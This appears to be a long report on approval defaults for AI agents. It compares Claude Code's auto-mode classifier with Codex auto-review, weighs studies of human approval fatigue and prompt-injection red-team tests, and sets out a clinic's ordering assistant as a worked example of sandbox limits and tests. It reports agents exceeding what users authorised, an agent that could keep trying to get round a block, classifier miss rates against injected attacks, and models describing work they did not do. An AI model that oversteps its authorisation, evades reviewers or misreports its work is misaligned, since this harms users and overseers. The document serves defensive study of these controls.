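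A user can clear many blocks by naming the action and its target in the conversation. Saying "you can force-push" isn't enough to let Claude overwrite a shared branch's history, because the user has to name the branch. Hard denials are stricter. For example, the classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

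The classifier also treats "don't deploy until I've looked" as a reason to block. It rereads that sentence from the conversation at every check, so the protection can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long session. A deny rule doesn't have this problem. Ask rules have become less dependable since 9 November, when Anthropic began letting add-ons that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto mode and stopped add-ons' tool calls from producing a prompt, even where the user has an ask rule. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply.

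Claude Code switches from auto mode back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. Nobody can change these thresholds, and the switch helps only if someone is there to answer. In March, Anthropic wrote that a scripted run would end when it reached a threshold. According to the November documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, so an agent could spend all night trying to get around a block unless a separate limit stops it.

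### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex has a similar reviewer, called auto-review, but it wasn't the default according to the June 2026 documentation. Approval requests went to the user unless someone changed the setting.

The two reviewers also cover different actions. Codex's reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, such as a command that has to leave the sandbox or a call to an outside app that would change something. Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands, even if they affect only the working folder.

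OpenAI's reviewer policy denies critical-risk actions. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule, while low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. If the reviewer fails, returns unreadable output or times out, Codex doesn't run the action.

Codex's arrangement is safer when a reviewer overlooks an ordinary command, because the sandbox still limits what the command can do. It gives less protection inside the workspace, where Codex could delete a week's work without review. If the reviewer wrongly approves a request to leave the sandbox, the sandbox no longer limits the approved action.

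### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic justified its new default largely with evidence about users, who approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. In March, the company had put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent.

People who approve 97 per cent of commands may still be reading them. If 995 of 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.5 per cent of the total. The figure for plans is hard to compare with the one for commands, because people reject plans that are incomplete or ill-judged as well as dangerous ones, and sending a plan back is a normal part of drafting it. Still, the difference suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand.

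As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that can run almost any code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

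A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The second figure combines very different choices, since someone who stops prompts for one harmless command hasn't given up on review. Even so, the strict default did not apply to a large share of use, because many people had chosen fewer interruptions over its protection. For them, having a second model approve actions is an improvement.

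### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested human review directly, using 1,053 testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

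The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

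Adding the tester's judgement to the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed. A second check adds little when the reviewer approves by habit, and it may give everyone else a false sense of security.

Fatigue was part of the problem. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. But even fresh testers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands, so asking people less often would not be enough if they still had to work out each command's consequences for themselves.

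The result is strong evidence against routine approval of commands, though the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in a special environment and had no project of their own to lose. People may take more care with their own files, or less when a deadline is close. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked commands by mistake in the same sessions, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The experiment also compares the classifier with the kind of review that works worst, since no group of testers worked inside a sandbox, approved a whole plan, or saw a prompt that explained in plain words what would happen.

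### Evidence from real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

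These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 auto ones. The rates above would give about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto sessions, so auto mode would do slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Auto mode does worse whenever its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

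Users also chose the mode themselves at that time. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review sensitive operations personally would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Similarly, Anthropic claims that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), but they may have been heavier users to begin with.

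In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. It missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. In the clinic, the same mistake would be to treat "sort out the gloves" as permission to buy them. Anthropic has since changed the underlying model and given the classifier more context, so the current rate may be lower.

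Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and withheld others for a second test. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but part of that gain came from attacks Anthropic had seen. On the withheld set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of the attacks it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set had also started at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to nearly 8 per cent (6 per cent still missed plus 1.8 per cent newly missed). The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks of the same general kind.

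Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review.

The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is probably due mostly to the Claude models, not to auto mode itself. With no reviewer, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger visible difference in Codex, where 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and no review.

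Ten runs of one scenario are also weaker evidence than ten different scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If repeated runs nearly always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 observations, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, and attackers who tune theirs against auto mode may do better. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time the results appeared, so the comparison with Codex may be out of date.

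### Simon Willison's case for a sandbox

Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed prompt injection closely, objected to auto mode on his blog the day it launched. He distrusts protections that rely on a model because the same input can produce different decisions. He also noted that the default rules let Claude install the outside software a project lists, which may be malicious. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

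In August, Willison agreed with Anthropic that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He was also unsure how any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions install a harmful package. He preferred to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that an attack on auto mode frequently succeeded, and again concluded that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

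If the clinic's assistant has a fixed limit, such as no outside connection, it can't send a patient's record to a stranger, however persuasive the hidden instruction. By contrast, a classifier with a miss rate of 7 or 11 per cent will eventually let something through if an attacker can keep trying. A sandbox has flaws too, and it can't distinguish good orders from bad ones once the connection to the supplier is open, so some form of review is still necessary.

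Anthropic's stated position is closer to Willison's than its choice of default suggests. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Judging by the experiment, few people do this, but the clinic could arrange its work so that the nurse can.

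### Whether a model can replace a person's judgement

Wang and colleagues argue that it can't. They give five reasons:

- The user's request is often too vague to serve as a standard for judging the agent's actions.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's mind, and no model can supply it.
- An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that reviews it.
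- A rule or approval states what a person wants, whereas a model has to infer it.
- None of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to check each action against the user's request.

The last reason is now outdated. Auto mode was already in preview when the survey ended in April 2026, and by August it was the default on several plans of one of the survey's most prominent products. It isn't fully automatic, because people still write its rules and answer its prompts, but developers evidently no longer agree that a person must review each risky action.

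The third reason is somewhat persuasive, though Anthropic's design weakens it by hiding tool results from the classifier. People can be manipulated too, and the experiment suggests that an attacker would often only need to wait until a user had answered 50 prompts.

The second reason is much stronger. Suppose the nurse knows that the clinic will close for renovation next week. An order for 40 boxes of gloves would look normal to any reviewer that hadn't heard about the closure, however capable it was. The classifier's mistakes about consent are a related problem, because the conversation often didn't make clear what the user had authorised. Better models may notice the uncertainty and ask, but a person still has to answer.

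The fourth reason doesn't justify as much human review as it may seem to. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that lets the agent read one project folder, and a program can enforce that rule exactly. A person sets the rule once, with time to think, so it reflects what they want much better than a click on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

They recognise this problem and describe users as "OK-button machines". They suggest improving the prompts and asking less often, as browser makers did when people ignored warnings about unsafe websites. One proposal is to approve low-risk actions automatically and ask a person about the others. They cite a research system of this kind that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 per cent.

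One program predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. Among Claude Code's users, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different groups of users and requests, so they don't show that the first program is useless. But past approvals are a poor model to imitate, because if people approve dangerous commands out of habit, a program that predicts their decisions perfectly will approve those commands too.

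People still need to decide what the agent is for, what it may never do and whether an unusual action makes sense. Anthropic's evidence is a good reason not to have people routinely approve commands, but it doesn't show that a model should make the few decisions that depend on what only the user knows.

### Approval defaults for the clinic

The clinic should ask a person to approve an action only when that person has information the software lacks. If the assistant prepares ten orders a week and makes 12 tool calls for each, approving every call would mean 120 prompts a week, most of them for reading a list or looking up a product code. Approving only the submission of each order would mean ten prompts, all of which the nurse can understand.

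| Action | Approval default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the copied stock list | Runs freely | The folder contains nothing sensitive, and the assistant can't change it |
| Write or delete drafts in the local folder | Runs freely | The manager keeps a daily copy |
| Save a draft with the approved supplier | Runs if it matches the connection record | A program can check every field, and nobody has bought anything yet |
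| Submit an order | The nurse approves the exact order | It spends money, and she knows what the clinic needs |
| Email a supplier in free text | A person approves each message and recipient | Nobody can recall it, and it could contain a patient's details |
| Repair the script that copies the stock list | A second model reviews commands inside a sandbox, and the manager approves the finished change | The commands are technical, but the manager can check the result on an old list |
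| Enable a function or add a supplier | The manager does it outside the assistant | The assistant shouldn't widen its own permissions |
| Anything that needs approval during the 6 a.m. run | Refused, with a notice to the manager | Nobody is there to answer |

Software enforces limits on every action in the table that runs without review. `bypassPermissions` and its equivalents might be acceptable on a disposable machine with test data, no working credentials and no connections, but none of the clinic's tasks require them.

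The approval screen for an order should help the nurse notice when something is unusual. If it says only "Allow `submit_order`?", she has to trust the assistant. A better screen would read "Buy 400 boxes of gloves for 3,200 dollars. Your last five orders were for 35 to 45 boxes." The gateway can produce that comparison from past orders without a model. It could also require her to type the quantity for any order more than twice the usual size, while ordinary orders need one click. If every order required typing, she would soon type the quantity out of habit too.

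A second model could check each order for less obvious problems, such as a product that doesn't match the nurse's request. It should be able to hold an order and explain why, but not to submit one. If it wrongly holds one order in 50, the clinic will have about ten unnecessary delays a year, and the nurse can clear each one in a minute. If it misses a bad order, she still sees the quantity and the price before the clinic buys anything.

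## Testing the defaults and keeping them in force

The nurse's approval screen protects the clinic only if no order can reach the supplier by another route. The clinic's limits exist in settings files and the gateway's code, but nobody has tried to get around them yet. The manager should try to before the assistant handles a real order, and again after every change.

A carefully written rule may not stop the right things. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

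### The clinic's settings in one place

The clinic wants the gateway to submit orders eventually, but that function stays off until the tests have passed.

| Area | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Functions on | Read the copied stock list, write local drafts, save and read drafts with one supplier | The flag check before execution |
| Functions off | Submit orders, send email, fill in web forms, import drafts into accounting, catalogue plugin, background price comparison | The flag check, plus a withheld credential where the action needs one |
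| Missing or damaged settings | Refuse the action and notify the manager | The flag check and the gateway |
| Changes to settings | The manager decides what anyone may enable, and a supplier's templates can only restrict | File permissions in the operating system |
| Files | Read one folder, write to another | The operating system |
| Network | No connection for the assistant's commands | The operating system |
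| Outside connection | One supplier, two actions, three data fields, until 31 December | The gateway |
| Credentials | None in the assistant's account | The gateway's separate account, and the supplier's system |
| Limits | 8 model calls per product search; 40 model calls, 80 tool calls, 10 minutes and 2 dollars per morning run; 10 supplier drafts a day | A shared counter, the operating system and the gateway |
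| Simulation | Test address, test credential, SIM- numbers and a label on every result | The gateway |
| Approval | The nurse approves each exact order once ordering is on, and the 6 a.m. run refuses anything that needs approval | The gateway |

### Six tests before the first real order

The tests belong on a spare computer, with an invented stock list, a test mailbox and a fake supplier.

| Test, in order | Expected result | Evidence |
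|---|---|---|
| Install afresh with no settings | The assistant answers questions but runs no function | The draft folder, the test mailbox and the fake supplier's account are empty |
| Remove the settings file, then corrupt it | The software refuses every function and notifies the manager | No new draft exists, and the notice has arrived |
| Attempt each disabled action | The software refuses and labels the refusal as one | Nothing new is in the mailbox, the supplier's account or the accounting system |
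| Attempt an unlisted connection | The connection fails | The log of a server that the tester controls has no entry |
| Force a loop to its limit | The run stops at 40 model calls and stays stopped until a person restarts it | A stand-in for the model has received 40 requests |
| Place a simulated order | Every copy of the result carries the label | The real supplier's order list is the same before and after, and the fake supplier has one new order |

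Evidence of whether a default worked always comes from the system that the action would have changed. The assistant's own report doesn't count, because models sometimes describe work they haven't done. Its logs can help find a cause, but an entry may be missing either because nothing happened or because the action bypassed the code that writes the log.

Testing the defaults on a fresh installation requires a clean user account. Settings files often remain after someone removes a program, and the tester would then be checking old settings instead of the defaults.

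For the corruption test, the tester deletes the file, restores it, and then damages it in several ways: cutting it off halfway, putting "false" in quotation marks, adding two conflicting entries, and removing permission to read it. The tester applies each kind of damage to a copy that worked a minute earlier, so they can tell what caused the refusal.

Testing disabled actions requires a short script that sends tool calls directly to the surrounding software. If the tester instead asks the assistant to email a supplier and the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the flag controlling email works. The test installation also needs a working password for the test mailbox, because without one the message would fail even if the flag were broken. The tester then checks separately that withholding the password prevents sending, with the flag on.

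A server log may be empty because the server was down, so the tester should first connect from an ordinary account and confirm that the log records the connection. The log of name lookups is worth checking too, because a lookup can carry data out even when the connection fails.

To force a loop, the tester replaces the model with a script that requests the same stock entry forever. A second version requests a new draft each time. However often the tester restarts the run, the fake supplier should never hold more than ten drafts at the end of a day. If the clinic runs two copies of the gateway, the test should include both. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents, warns that all copies must share their counters. With separate counters, two copies with a limit of ten would let through up to 20 drafts.

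An installation that refused everything would pass several of these tests, so the tester finishes by giving the assistant an ordinary job. The assistant reads the list, drafts an order for gloves and saves it with the fake supplier, where exactly one draft should appear.

### The 6 a.m. job that skipped the check

Suppose the tester tries each of three disabled actions (email, ordering and the web form) by three routes: a request from the nurse, a scripted tool call and the scheduled stock check. Eight of the nine attempts end in a refusal. In the ninth, the tester starts the 6 a.m. stock check with gloves below their minimum level. The log ends with "Stock check complete" and contains no refusal, but the test mailbox contains a message to a supplier.

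The programmer who wrote the job had called `execute` directly instead of `run`, so the software never checked the email flag. On the clinic's real computer, the missing mail password would have stopped the message, so the fault could have gone unnoticed until someone supplied a password for another purpose.

The repair has four parts:

1. The programmer changes the job so that it calls `run`.
2. The programmer moves `execute` to a part of the program that only `run` can reach, and searches for other direct calls.
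3. The tester runs the job again and finds a refusal in the log, a notice to the manager and an empty mailbox.
4. The tester repeats all six tests, because the repair has changed code that every function uses.

Developers then add the failed attempt to the automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. *aiAuthZ* recommends this for a closely related fault, in which an agent keeps a built-in tool that does the same thing as one behind the gateway. The gateway's settings look correct, but the agent can bypass the gateway by using the built-in tool.

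### What a clean result shows

Let *p* be the chance that one trial fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 5 per cent after 60 trials with no failures, and about 1 per cent after 300. A single failure in 60 trials would raise the limit to about 8 per cent.

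A run of 300 clean trials can't rule out a 1 per cent failure rate, which would mean three or four failures a year in a job that runs every morning. That rate may be acceptable for an error that leaves a duplicate draft. But if the error would disclose a patient's record, the clinic needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the failure rate, such as leaving the names out of the stock list.

The rule also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the situations the assistant will meet. In the clinic's test, sixty requests for an email through the nurse's screen would all have passed, but the 6 a.m. job would still have sent its message every time gloves ran low. When ordinary code makes the decision, repeating the same input mostly repeats the same answer, so trying every route once is far more useful.

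When a model makes the decision, repeated runs do vary, but they share the same wording, files and tools. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). Six scenarios run ten times each make 60 runs. If *r* is 0.5, those 60 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 5 per cent to roughly a quarter. Testers rarely know *r*, so counting scenarios is safer than counting runs.

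### What researchers find in real installations

*AgentWorm* (2026) examined 36 backup configuration files from real installations of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines. Twenty-nine required a login at the agent's gateway, so most of these operators had thought about who could reach the agent, but none of the 36 files enabled the sandbox or restricted which commands the agent could run. By the 3/*n* rule, as many as 8.3 per cent of all installations could still have the sandbox enabled. *AgentWorm* gives 9.7 per cent because its interval is two-sided, with 2.5 per cent allowed for error at each end. Both figures assume a random sample, which these backup files probably aren't.

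OpenClaw also shows how a sound default can disappear during installation. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* nevertheless counted 21,639 installations on the public internet on 31 January 2026, by searching for the titles of their control pages. Other counts are higher:

- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
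- Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a count by the company SecurityScorecard of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses.
- *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March.

The dates and methods differ too much for these numbers to show a growth rate. Although the installations in the January count were reachable, most still required a token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud deployment and users' own choices. Anyone who moves an agent from a laptop to a server should therefore repeat the tests there.

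Two studies examined the servers that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, then sent each the protocol's opening message. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, and when they checked 100 by hand, they found one false positive. Of the live servers, 40.55 per cent required no authentication to use their tools. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one, meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

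In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers in July and tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, the protocol's standard login procedure. This is consistent with the lower figure, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of servers lacked OAuth, including the 29 per cent that used keys or fixed tokens. Padilla also found that 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. An approved server's address may therefore soon stop working, and the owner of the connection should check who controls the address before renewing.

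Configuration files in public code repositories are easier to study. For *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 repositories. They call the 2,660 with at least two kinds of agent component "setups". A second program rechecked the findings, a model judged disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

| Finding | Share of the 2,660 setups |
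|---|---|
| A Model Context Protocol server with no fixed version | 9.8% |
| Advance approval for almost any command, in a settings file | 2.5% |
| Broad advance approval of tools, in a skill (a reusable set of instructions) | 3.8% |
| At least one of these | 15.4% |

Among the setups that declared a Model Context Protocol server, 24.5 per cent left at least one version open. Among the setups with settings files or hooks, 12.6 per cent approved almost any command.

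Kapner and colleagues measured what the files declare, not what happens when an agent runs. Their scanner had treated broad approvals of the `find` command as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs, but Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use. The second program had the same error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. A clinic that only reads its settings files could similarly overestimate or underestimate what its agent can do.

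Many configuration files contain no permissions. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) analysed 328 Claude Code files and found that they mostly covered engineering practices, especially software architecture. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) collects 18,167 files and cites earlier work in which most repositories had only instruction files for the model. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found agent configuration in 846 of 10,008 repositories, or 8.45 per cent. Its sample included only repositories with at least one of the configuration files it tracked, so this isn't the share for GitHub as a whole.

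*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in Model Context Protocol configuration files, 2,117 of which were valid. The clinic's gateway keeps its key outside the connection record partly for this reason.

Public repositories also leave out the approvals that build up on users' machines. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code saves them in a local settings file that users don't share with the project. The 2.5 per cent figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that about half of Claude Code's terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands.

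### How permissions drift

Much permission drift happens in those local files. Each click on "always allow" makes sense at the time, and nothing later prompts the user to revoke the approval. Wang and colleagues found that production agents mostly let users widen an agent's scope during a session but not narrow it. Their examples include Claude Code's saved approvals, Gemini CLI's requests for more access and Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions. They name only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw as supporting narrowing, although their appendix adds edits to Claude Code's settings.

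One passage says that few of the 21 products show users how an agent's scope has changed during a session, while another says that none does. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists the current rules and lets the user edit them. This helps, but the list doesn't show which rules the user approved in a hurry.

A user can also widen an agent's permissions with a single keystroke. Since version 2.1.247, some of the shell command prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code have included an extra option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. The user may be thinking only about that command, but choosing this option also hands over the review of all later ones.

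Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and surveyed another 115. They conclude that a product shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the nurse refuses an order for 400 boxes of gloves, the assistant shouldn't infer that the clinic no longer wants gloves, and it shouldn't try to order 399 boxes instead.

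Temporary exceptions widen access less visibly. Suppose that during a shortage the manager lets the assistant read last year's orders to compare prices. The comparison takes an afternoon, but the permission remains because no one is responsible for removing it.

Updates can change what an agent may do without any action from the user. The clearest example is Claude Code's switch from manual approval to auto mode. Updates that make settings stricter can also cause problems. According to Anthropic, some scripted runs that didn't specify a mode could start in auto mode before version 2.1.302, for instance when the user had turned off telemetry. They now start in Manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval unless someone has arranged for that approval. This is safer, but a nightly job that relied on the old behaviour might complete only part of its work.

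If a server has no fixed version, the next start may download a newer program with different tools, even when nobody has updated the agent or changed the settings file.

Some installations never receive an improved default. Ollama is a program that runs language models on a user's own machine, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable copies of it for a year. A release from 2024 was the most common version over that year and was still among the top three in each of the last five months. Ollama is a model server, not an agent, but an agent's vendor should also expect old versions to stay in use after it changes a default.

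### Four remedies for drift

**Expiry** works because a forgotten exception then ends instead of leaving access open. The gateway should reject any exception that has no end date. According to Kapner and colleagues, Claude Code already has a similar limit for skills, whose advance approval of tools lasts only until the user's next message.

**A view of current grants** should show who gave each one, why, and when the agent last used it. The clinic's might look like this in mid-December:

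| Grant | Given | Reason | Last used | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save drafts with the glove supplier | 1 December | To stop retyping orders | Today | 31 December |
| Read last year's orders | 3 December | One price comparison | 3 December | No date |
| Save 25 drafts a day instead of 10 | 8 December | Restocking after the stocktake | 9 December | 16 December |

The permission to read last year's orders is the obvious one to remove. It was probably granted before the gateway began requiring an end date, so the manager should look for others like it.

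Before and after installing each update on the spare computer, the manager should save a list of the values the software actually uses. Both lists should cover local files, built-in defaults, the available tools and the exact version of every server, because comparing only the shared settings file would miss most of the changes described above. The manager then has someone explain every difference and repeats the six tests before updating the clinic's own machine.

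The clinic should also write down every setting it relies on, even those that match the current default. Claude Code's move to auto mode mainly affected people who had relied on the old default without writing it down.

Whoever is responsible for a setting should get notice before its default changes. Claude Code displays a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode, after the change has taken effect. In a terminal the notice appears only once, so the person at the keyboard may see it and the administrator may not. A better notice would arrive a few weeks earlier and include the old value, the new value, the date of the change and the line that keeps the old behaviour. An urgent security fix that tightens a default can't always wait that long, but a change that gives the agent more freedom usually can.

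### Measuring whether the defaults are too strict

Expiry dates and refusals cost people time, and a default that costs too much won't last, as the heavy use of Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode suggests. The clinic can watch for this with three measures:

- **Bypass** is the share of work that people do around the protection. In a programming tool, this is the share of users or sessions with the protection off. In the clinic, it is the share of orders in the supplier's records that have no matching draft from the assistant.
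- **Legitimate actions blocked** is the share of acceptable requests that the software refuses. The manager has to review the refusals to know which were acceptable.
- **Time to an exception** runs from the refusal to a working permission or a clear no. The longest wait matters as well as the median, because one bad week can teach people to go around the system.

Suppose that in one month the assistant makes 480 tool calls and the software refuses 15. The manager judges that 12 of the 15 were acceptable, so the software blocked only 2.5 per cent (12 of 477) of the calls that were neither mistakes nor attacks. But nine of those 12 were drafts with a delivery note such as "use the back door". The nurse placed six of the 40 orders in the supplier's records by telephone, so the bypass rate is 15 per cent. The median exception took a day, but one took nine days because the manager was on holiday.

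The manager could add a delivery field with three fixed choices and let a deputy approve exceptions. This is a narrower fix than letting the assistant send free text to the supplier, which would also let it send a patient's name. If the measures work, both the refusals and the telephone orders should fall the following month.

Good numbers need checking too. A month without refusals may mean that the settings fit the work, or that a new job is skipping the check. To find out which, the manager can attempt one disabled action each month and see whether it is refused. A bypass rate of zero means little if the staff have stopped ordering gloves through the assistant and nobody has compared its drafts with the supplier's records. It can also be a bad sign when exceptions are approved very quickly, because the manager may be approving them out of habit.
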